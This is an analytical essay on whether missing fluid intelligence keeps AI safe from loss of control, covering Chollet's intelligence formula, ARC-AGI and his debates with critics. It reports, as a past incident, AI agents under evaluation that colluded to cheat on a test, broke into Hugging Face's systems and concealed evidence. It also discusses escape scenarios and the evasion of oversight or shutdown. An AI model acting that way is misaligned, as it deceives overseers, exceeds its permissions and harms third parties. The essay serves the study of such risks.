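# Whether Lacking Fluid Intelligence Makes AI Systems Safe from Loss of Control

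## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

In discussions of AI safety, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at very great cost, or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, traces this worry back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener and finds that experts still disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Some of those who think it unlikely, at least for the systems that exist today, argue that these systems do well on problems that resemble their training and badly on problems that do not. They conclude that a system that tried to escape its developers and stay free would meet one unfamiliar problem after another and eventually fail.

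The missing ability is usually called fluid intelligence, a term from the psychology of human intelligence tests. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on what that term means and on what counts as losing control.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943. He wanted a test of adult intelligence that schooling and culture would not distort, and he had come to think that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes the passage in which he describes fluid ability as a "purely general ability" to perceive relations between things, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Forming those habits required fluid ability, but using them no longer does.

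A bookkeeper who fills in the same tax form every spring is using crystallized ability. She needs no insight to do it, and she may well be quicker at sixty than she was at thirty. She would need fluid ability to play a card game she had never seen if nobody explained the rules, because she would have to work them out from what the other players did.

Cattell owed much of the idea to Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who tested patients after brain surgery and had already distinguished two kinds of intelligence, which he called A and B. One of Hebb's patients was a thirty-year-old man whose right temporal lobe had been removed eight years earlier. He scored well above average on language tests but below average on non-verbal ones, and he failed one of the non-verbal tests completely. Hebb remarked that the man's result on the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test of the day, could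 easily have convinced an examiner that nothing was wrong. The case shows that a high score on one kind of material can hide a serious gap elsewhere, although the distinction between verbal and non-verbal ability is not quite the same as the one between crystallized and fluid intelligence.

Hebb also observed, more importantly for AI, that a superior way of responding may take intellectual power to appear the first time, but not necessarily to last. Someone who has merely learned a method can use it, even if it took insight to discover.

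Debates about AI use these terms somewhat differently from Cattell. In these debates, fluid intelligence means the ability to solve problems for which neither training nor experience has supplied a method. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on the contrast between this ability and stored skill. The machine counterpart of crystallized ability is familiar skill, meaning competence at tasks that resemble a system's training, however complex those tasks are. Applying Cattell's terms to machines can mislead, because he inferred fluid ability from correlations among people's test scores, and a machine's abilities may not correlate as human ones do.

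### Models, agents and training experience

Most of the systems in question are built around a language model, an AI model that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights, the strengths of the connections between these units, store what it has learned. Developers first run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. They then train it further on chosen examples, and they also reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, they can reward the model simply for being correct. Many recent models, which developers call reasoning systems, also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

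By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software around the model, its harness, passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose another command. This repeats until the program works or the budget runs out.

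A task lies inside a model's training experience if the model learned the methods needed to solve it in training, even if the task itself is new. For example, a model that has processed enough Romantic poetry can recognise or write a new poem in that style because the kind of problem is familiar. A task lies outside training experience if it requires something the model did not learn in training. Engineers call a breakdown on such a task an out-of-distribution failure.

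Most tasks fall somewhere between these extremes, since novelty comes in degrees, and a small amount can be enough to upset a system. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal in training. An unfamiliar situation can therefore leave a system competent but misdirected rather than helpless, which weakens the hope that novelty will act as a safeguard.

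Outsiders also have difficulty telling how familiar a task is to a model, because developers publish little about their training data. Test questions sometimes end up in that data and inflate the scores. A model can also learn a method from a few examples in its instructions, which researchers call in-context learning. A problem solved this way may be unlike anything in the training data but similar to the examples the model was just given.

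### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control if nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Such scenarios vary in severity, and some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, a system undermines human control, for instance by evading oversight or preventing people from shutting it down. In the passive form, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society that their control lapses without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the active form: the system must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to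 do so. The argument from fluid intelligence concerns only the first condition.

Much AI misbehaviour falls well short of loss of control. An agent that deletes a file its user told it to keep, or that reaches a computer outside its permissions, has taken an unauthorized action, but somebody notices, stops the process and repairs the damage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In a brief on the case, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a United Nations panel distinguished two kinds of failure. Some failures come from missing knowledge or random error, and greater competence reduces them. In others, a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, and greater competence can make matters worse.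 The panel placed the break-in in the second group because the agents were working together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. Still, the incident was contained without prohibitive cost, so it was not loss of control under the definition in Bengio and colleagues.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control differently. By its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition does not mention the cost of recovery, so a short episode could meet it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two definitions hardly come from rival camps. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat uncertainty about it as evidence that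 AI systems will stay controllable.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, collected a range of definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply the term to a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Some researchers use it only in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The choice of definition can decide whether current systems count as safe. If only a superintelligence could bring about loss of control, current systems are safe from it by definition, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face already meet the senators' definition.

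Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still manage it, perhaps at great sacrifice. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. Most unauthorized actions to date look like deviations. The definition in Bengio and colleagues covers strict loss of control and the bounded cases that require greater sacrifice to manage. The skeptical argument is reassuring only if it uses "loss of control" in this sense.

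Misuse by people is also a different problem from loss of control. A criminal who gets an AI system to write malicious software has not lost control of it, because the system is doing what he wants. The borderline case is a person who directs a system to escape human control, whether from malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. That person starts the process deliberately, but afterwards nobody controls the system. The argument from fluid intelligence would apply to this case too, since the system would need the same abilities no matter who started the process.

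### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Current AI systems lack fluid intelligence.
2. Escaping human control, and staying out of it, requires fluid intelligence.
3. So current AI systems cannot escape human control.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If escape requires fluid intelligence and current systems don't have enough of it, they will not escape. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and hold either that current systems have enough fluid intelligence or that escape does not require it. Rejecting a premise would remove this reason for confidence, but it would not prove that current systems can escape, because they might lack something else they need, such as access to the right computers.

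The argument is valid only if "fluid intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, and its meaning can easily shift between them. Premise 1 is easiest to defend if it means that AI systems handle new problems less well than people do. Premise 2 is easiest to defend if it means that an escaping system would have to handle at least some new problems. Those two claims don't show that AI systems are safe from loss of control, because a system can be worse than people at new problems and still handle them well enough to escape.

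Suppose, as a simplification, that novelty can be measured on a single scale. Let *a* be the greatest novelty a system can handle, and let *n(s)* be the greatest novelty it would have to handle in a scenario *s*. The argument works only if *a* < *n(s)* for every scenario in which a system escapes and stays free. A single scenario in which *n(s)* ≤ *a* would make premise 2 false as a general claim, though the premise could still hold for all the others.

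The scenarios differ in how well a system could prepare for them. Copying files to a rented server is routine work for a programmer, and public manuals explain how to do it. Holding out for years against defenders who keep changing their methods looks much harder to prepare for. A system might therefore leave its test environment by familiar means and then fail at the first countermeasure it had not met before, in which case the episode would end as an unauthorized action. Passive loss of control involves no escape, so even if both premises were true, the argument would not show that AI systems are safe from it.

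### Safe for how long?

Few people assert the argument in this bare form. The closest public statement is probably the University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), about research with the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to the release, large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat". This moves from something like premise 1 to a conclusion broader than step 3 without stating premise 2. The researchers had run thousands of experiments on tasks that were new to the models, and they concluded that in-context learning, memory and proficiency in language could explain what the models did. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, made a narrower claim than the headline. She said the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking skills that people associate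 with specific threats, but that this did not mean AI is no threat at all.

People who say that AI is safe for reasons such as its lack of fluid intelligence may be making quite different claims. The most modest is that AI is safe now. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They reported that agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and "often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles". Only the last of these failings has much to do with fluid intelligence. Their evidence stops in December 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. A claim about current systems has to be checked again with every new generation of models.

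The claim at the other extreme is that AI is safe in principle. Bengio and colleagues mention experts who hold that AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control. Poor test results from existing models cannot establish this, because someone may one day build a machine that works differently, so the claim needs an argument about machines in general.

An intermediate claim between these two is that AI is safe until someone invents a new kind of it. The University of Bath release falls in this category. It predicted that as language models grew, they would produce more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". A year later, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. That looks like a failed prediction,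 but a defender could reply that Olympiad problems, though hard, resemble the problems in training, or that a reasoning system is already a new kind of AI, so the prediction never covered it. A defender could give the second reply after any advance, unless the person making the claim had said beforehand what would count as a new kind.

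## How does François Chollet separate intelligence from skill?

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, was working at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In it, he objected to how AI researchers measured progress. They would choose a task that people need intelligence to do, build a system that did it better than people, and treat the result as a step toward intelligent machines.

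Chollet thinks this inference works for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would help her learn many other things. A machine can play just as well using methods that don't carry over to most other tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By then researchers knew how to build a strong chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge was much use beyond similar board games.

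### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill for a system, for example by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes her solution as a program, the program has skill at that puzzle, but the skill comes from the engineer's intelligence.

The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table could play any video game well, but it would generalize no better than when it was nearly empty, because its rule for judging similarity never changes.

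For example, the AI system OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, not as the skill itself. He presents this as a useful definition for research rather than the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue, includes the reply that the broad everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, though efficient learning is surely one sign of it.

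### The formula

Chollet's formula compares what a learner achieves with the information it needed to achieve it. The learner practises a task and then produces a skill program, a fixed procedure that someone can test on new situations. When a company trains a neural network to play a game, the training process is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner and skill to the program.

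Chollet measures information using algorithmic complexity. *H*(*x*) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y* as input. If *y* contains most of *x*, *H*(*x* | *y*) is small.

Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough in the test, and let *A* be the learner before any practice. The formula uses these quantities:

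- Priors: *P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)] / *H*(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the learner contains from the start.
- Experience: *E* is the amount of relevant information in the practice material that is new to the learner. At each step *t* it is *H*(*S* | *Aₜ*) − *H*(*S* | *Aₜ*, *dₜ*), where *Aₜ* is the learner at that step and *dₜ* the data it receives. *E* is the sum over all steps, divided by *H*(*S*).
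- Generalization difficulty: *GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *A*) / *H*(*S*), where *R* is the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice. This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both *R* and the untrained learner. (Chollet's wording calls it the share that they "explain", but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line, each labeled true or false. Suppose the practice points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if greater than zero". The test then includes −0.1, which is true, but the rule labels it false. A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The task is difficult in Chollet's sense because the simplest way to do well in practice isn't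 good enough in the test.

The intelligence *I* of a system, over a chosen range of tasks, is then:

*I* = average over tasks of { *ω* · *θ* · sum over *C* of [ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ] }

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω*, the task value, is the importance the evaluator gives to reaching that level. *C* is a course of practice that brings the learner to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. A learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower, because the probabilities of its successful courses add up to less than one.

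Suppose *S* is 1,000 bits long and two learners both start with 200 of those bits, so that *P* = 0.2. The practice material consists of ten lessons, each containing a different 80 of the missing bits. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so *E* = 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8. The slow learner has to repeat each lesson ten times before absorbing any of it, and the content is new to it every time, so *E* = 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8. Let *GD* be 0.5 for both, set *ω* · *θ* to 1, and assume that practice always succeeds. The fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the slow learner 0.5 / (0.2 + 8), or about 0.06. Both end with the same skill, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent.

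A system with the complete solution built in would score zero, however well it performed, because no part of the solution would be missing and *GD* would be zero. *GD* also falls toward zero if the practice material covers the possible test situations so densely that the simplest way to do well on it also works in the test.

Nobody can use the formula to score a real language model, because no general method exists for computing *H*. But the formula does clarify what lacking fluid intelligence would mean. The score is an average over tasks that someone has chosen and weighted, and can be any value from zero up. Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" that a system either has or lacks.

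### From local to extreme generalization

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalize beyond the situations they have encountered. A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete list of positions does not generalize at all, because the list already covers every possible position. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known kind when given many examples, as when an image classifier trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs correctly labels a new photograph.

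Broad generalization covers a whole domain of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he considered living things the only example of extreme generalization, and thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization.

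Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, illustrates the difference with the problem of landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the task. People can land the rocket in one or a few attempts because they worked out the physics.

A task can be new to a system even though its developers foresaw it and prepared the system for it. A test that uses such a task may measure the developers' foresight instead of the system's ability to generalize. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalization, in which the task is new to both the system and its developers.

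### A code library and a programmer

Chollet compares a language model to a library of code. In training, the model stores millions of small programs for processing text, and the user's prompt works like a search query that retrieves one. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of asking for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in the programming language Python. The model retrieves its knowledge of sorting and a program for imitating pirates, then applies the program to that knowledge. Because the model can blend stored programs, it may produce text that nobody has written before.

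On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Chollet compared intelligence to the programmer who writes such code. The programmer looks at a new problem, forms a mental model of it and writes instructions that handle every case she can anticipate. The finished program is "crystallized", in the sense of Cattell's crystallized ability, and will never handle a case she missed. Chollet told Carroll that fitting a curve to data, which is how neural networks learn, has very low but non-zero intelligence. He rated it so low because it needs so much data for each solution.

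In June 2024 he supported this view with the example of the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. A programmer who understood the method would find all three equally easy.

### How ARC-AGI tests the idea

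The 2019 paper ended with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be that every shape inside another changes colour. The solver then has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

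Several features of the design follow from the definition of intelligence. Every task is unique, so stored solutions don't help. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, the tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, counting, simple geometry and goal-directed behaviour that people seem to have from birth or very early childhood. Chollet also kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

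ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and kept the grids but used rules with more steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for a task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the foundation to run the tests and a yearly competition.

The foundation believes that developers have since trained models to be skilled at both versions, whether or not they meant to. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its own correct reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material,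 but not how much that material contributed to its score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, describes this as a move from static to interactive reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, such as four or five keys or clicking on a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

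The developers checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve only as a demonstration. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and made them harder and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less.

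The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game. If *h* is the human figure for a level and *a* is the AI system's, the level score is:

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

*ARC-AGI-3* prints its formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scoring program, writes the rule as above. An unfinished level scores zero. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%.

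Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the last counts for 5/15 of the score and the first for 1/15. A system that matched the human action count on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. If it had taken twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final result is the average over all games.

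The human figure for each level counts only people who completed it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation took the median number of actions among those who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values if their number was even. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels.

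Counting actions penalises trial and error, as Chollet intended. In official tests, partly to save money, the foundation stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the human median. The system that needed 100 actions in the example above would therefore normally score zero. This makes the score a poor measure of whether a system would eventually succeed. An agent trying to get out of a test environment might have thousands of attempts, with no penalty for using them.

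Thinking, however, does not add to the count, because only moves that affect the game count as actions. The format may also affect the results. *DiG-bench* (2026) used five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but replace the grids with short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The copies were not exact, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 comes from difficulty with visual material rather than slow learning.

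### What memorization can do in a static world

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, asked Chollet whether the distinction between skill and intelligence matters in practice. Patel asked whether a model would still only be memorizing if companies recorded the screens of all remote workers, trained the model on the recordings and replaced all the workers with it.

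Chollet accepted that "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution," meaning a range of situations that does not change, so stored methods keep working. He compared life to a map. Someone with a complete and permanent map could memorize every route and never need to work one out. In his view, people need intelligence because life involves change, novelty and uncertainty, which leave parts of their map blank and other parts out of date.

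He also thought that very little of life is static. He said that a self-driving car trained around San Francisco would fail in London, and that if a language model took a programmer's job, the boss would probably notice on the first day.

Chollet was talking about jobs, but his concession applies to any task. If every task an escaping system had to do came from a static distribution, it could in principle do them all with skills it already had. We can't tell from Chollet's definition of intelligence how much change the system would face, because that depends on computer networks and the people who defend them.

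Patel objected mainly that generalization is a matter of degree. Some people do badly on puzzles that others find trivial, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. He thought larger models were moving along the same scale, because they had learned to solve school mathematics problems that smaller ones could not. He also called it a double standard to say that a child has learned algebra but that a model has memorized it. He pointed out that Gemini 1.5 could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar of it.

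Chollet agreed with some of this. He said that people constantly mix memory with reasoning, that much of what they learn at school is memorization, and that language models generalize to some degree because they have to compress what they learn into reusable pieces. When Patel suggested that language models covered the earliest part of a spectrum, he replied, "I think so." But he denied that larger models would move much further along it. He thought that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but the same ability to generalize, and that Gemini had probably found a template in its training data that suited the rare language.

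Chollet reasoned that a neural network is a curve fitted to data, which can only generalize locally. To generalize more broadly, a system would have to search for new programs while it works on a problem, with the network guiding the search. His evidence was that language models failed at ARC puzzles, which are simple but unfamiliar.

Patel and Chollet therefore disagreed more about how hard it would be to get more generalization than about whether it comes in degrees. Patel said his more optimistic friends expected to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years. Chollet called this an empirical question and guessed that it was the hard part. About six months later, OpenAI's reasoning system o3 did well enough on ARC-AGI-1 that Chollet called the result a breakthrough.

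The optimists were closer on the timing, but Chollet had a point about what was missing, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. In January 2025, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence", although passing shows little about how close the system is to human intelligence. Someone who relies on his work can therefore argue only that AI systems have too little fluid intelligence, not that they have none.

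The foundation where Chollet designs the benchmarks now places the limit elsewhere, holding that reasoning systems can automate work in any field where the underlying model knows the subject well and can learn from exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. Programming meets both conditions, and so may much of computer intrusion, where a command either gains access or returns an error.

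## Why does Chollet reject AI catastrophe?

Chollet argued against AI catastrophe before he published his definition of intelligence or the ARC puzzles. In a 2017 essay, he denied that a machine could rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. In 2024 he gave a different reason, that general intelligence would be harmless unless people deliberately built other things around it. Neither argument is the three-step argument from fluid intelligence, although the 2024 one contains something like its first premise.

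### The intelligence explosion

The essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", attacked an old idea about how people might lose control of AI. In this scenario, someone builds a "seed AI" that is slightly better than people at solving problems. It designs a better AI, which designs an even better one, and the AIs soon far surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who coined the term in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

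Chollet first objected that intelligence is always specialized for a particular situation. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus and asked whether it would survive more than a few days, since the brain is adapted to a body with hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

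Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any order, where the past tells you nothing about the future. Our world has regularities, and in such a world some methods are more general than others. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a way of predicting an unknown coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as:

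(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which gives 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A simpler rule that always answers 0.73 is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it adapts to other coins too. But it ignores the order of the flips. If they run heads, tails, tails four times, it puts the chance of heads next at 5/14, or about 36%, while a person notices the pattern and confidently expects heads. People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine could not be more general than people. Chollet's own 2019 paper, which treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, is closer to Yudkowsky's reply than to Chollet's essay.

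Chollet also argued in the essay that the environment limits what any intelligence can do. A clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would change little.

Yudkowsky objected that the same reasoning would seem to prove that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees, yet people have walked on the moon and no chimpanzee has built a rocket. Human brains are all nearly alike, so the modest gap between a genius and everyone else is weak evidence about what a much larger or faster machine could do. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. Chollet's later work suggests he would reply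 that AlphaGo Zero gained its skill through unlimited practice. But a system could become skilled at some real work in the same way.

Chollet's remaining objection was that friction limits self-improving systems. Such systems are common, he wrote. Better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to expand, and investors reinvest their gains. He argued that these processes do not grow explosively, because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck or an opponent pushes back. He thought science was perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that it advances at a roughly linear pace.

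The critics disagreed with Chollet on this point, and partly with each other. Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of the world economy, but he accepted that recent science looked linear and blamed human bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak said in a blog post that science has been accelerating because it uses its own results. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that friction shows only that growth must stop somewhere, and it could become dangerous long before then.

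Barak accepted other parts of the essay. He agreed that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone great influence over history, and he disliked talk of AI as a new species. But he wrote that he was "with the alarmists" in worrying about deploying technology that people can't fully predict and that could do great harm. His position shows that the essay settles little about loss of control. A system could escape and stay free without ever improving itself, so even a sound argument against an intelligence explosion would rule out only one route to loss of control.

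The point about tools even counts against the argument from fluid intelligence. If most of what people can do comes from accumulated knowledge and external tools, then a language model that has learned from much of the internet and can use a command line already has much of what makes people capable, so its weakness at new problems would matter less.

### What he told Carroll

Near the end of their June 2024 conversation, Carroll asked Chollet whether he saw much chance of AI taking over the world. Chollet said no and gave several arguments.

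One of Chollet's reasons is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not exist and, he said, "we have nothing today that would lead to it". His foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He said research was on an "off ramp" and needed new ideas. He had just dismissed the hope that AI would invent AGI by itself. Even senior software engineers can't invent AGI, he said, so language models, which are far worse at new problems, had no chance. He also expected little from automated search, because people already come up with good ideas easily and testing them takes far more resources.

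This argument is about AI systems as of June 2024, and new systems can overturn it. Chollet also assumes that only AGI could take over, which is a stronger version of the premise that escape requires fluid intelligence. He gave Carroll no separate reason for this assumption.

His next argument would apply even to a machine with full general intelligence. Intelligence, as he defines it, finds paths to goals but does not provide the goals. Similarly, a navigation app can find the quickest route to the airport without wanting to go there.

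To build a system like Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, someone would also have to give it values, the ability to set its own goals, and the autonomy to perceive and act without going through people. Chollet saw no reason to do that. He noted that no existing machine could maintain itself indefinitely, if only because it needs a power supply. He compared AGI to an efficient source of energy, which people can use for clean power or for a bomb, and he did think people might use AGI to do harm.

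An escaped system would need less independence than the point about power implies. Malicious software runs on electricity that its victims pay for, and they may not know it is there. An escaped system's dependence on people for power would give them control only if they could find the machines it runs on and were willing to turn them off.

Lastly, he thought it was pointless to plan for the risks of something unknown. "We don't know what AGI really looks like," he said, and he expected people to make meaningful progress on handling it once they started to have it. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence that AGI would be just a tool. If we don't know what AGI will look like, we can't know that its builders will leave out goals and autonomy. He could reply that intelligence is by definition a pathfinding ability, however it is built. That is consistent, but we can't infer from a definition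 of intelligence what else a company will put into the same machine.

### "Dangerous even before you add intelligence"

Chollet then described to Carroll how someone would make a dangerous machine. They would build an agent with autonomous senses, autonomous means of acting, its own values and a hidden process for setting goals without human supervision, and then give it superintelligence. But he added that such an agent "already starts being dangerous even before you add intelligence".

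That remark contradicts the popular argument. If lacking fluid intelligence were enough to make a system safe, an agent with goals and the power to act would be safe until it became intelligent, and Chollet said it wouldn't be. Because he had just mentioned superintelligence, he may have meant only the weaker claim that such an agent would become dangerous before it reached that level.

Chollet's two statements are consistent. His reassurance was about intelligence without goals or autonomy, and his warning was about goals and autonomy without much intelligence. Together they imply that autonomy is the thing to watch. A system can also be dangerous without being able to escape human control permanently. A self-driving lorry with faulty brakes is dangerous, for example, but it won't try to evade capture. His warning therefore supports a claim about harm, but leaves open how much intelligence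 a system would need to stay out of human control.

Chollet's view is still quite close to that of the threat modelers, the researchers who work out step by step how an AI catastrophe could happen. Like him, they look at what an agent can reach, what it is trying to do and who can stop it. They disagree mainly over how a dangerous agent would come to exist. Chollet told Carroll that someone would have to engineer the danger "very deliberately".

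### Who would engineer the danger?

That claim could mean either that someone has to intend the harm, or only that someone has to intend the features that make the harm possible. Chollet's example of Skynet fits the second meaning, because the people who built it in the films wanted a defence system and did not intend a war with it.

Companies now build some of those features on purpose, because customers pay for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, advertises that it takes in new requirements and answers side questions "without dropping the broader task". Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI planned to offer the model within days to everyone on several paid ChatGPT plans, and to developers for $10 per million units of input text and $50 per million units of output. Once such a model is set up as an agent, it can sense and act, which are both on Chollet's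 list. In the same interview, Chollet advised people not to delegate any decisions to a language model, or even to let one write their emails. His view of AI as a harmless tool assumes that customers follow such advice.

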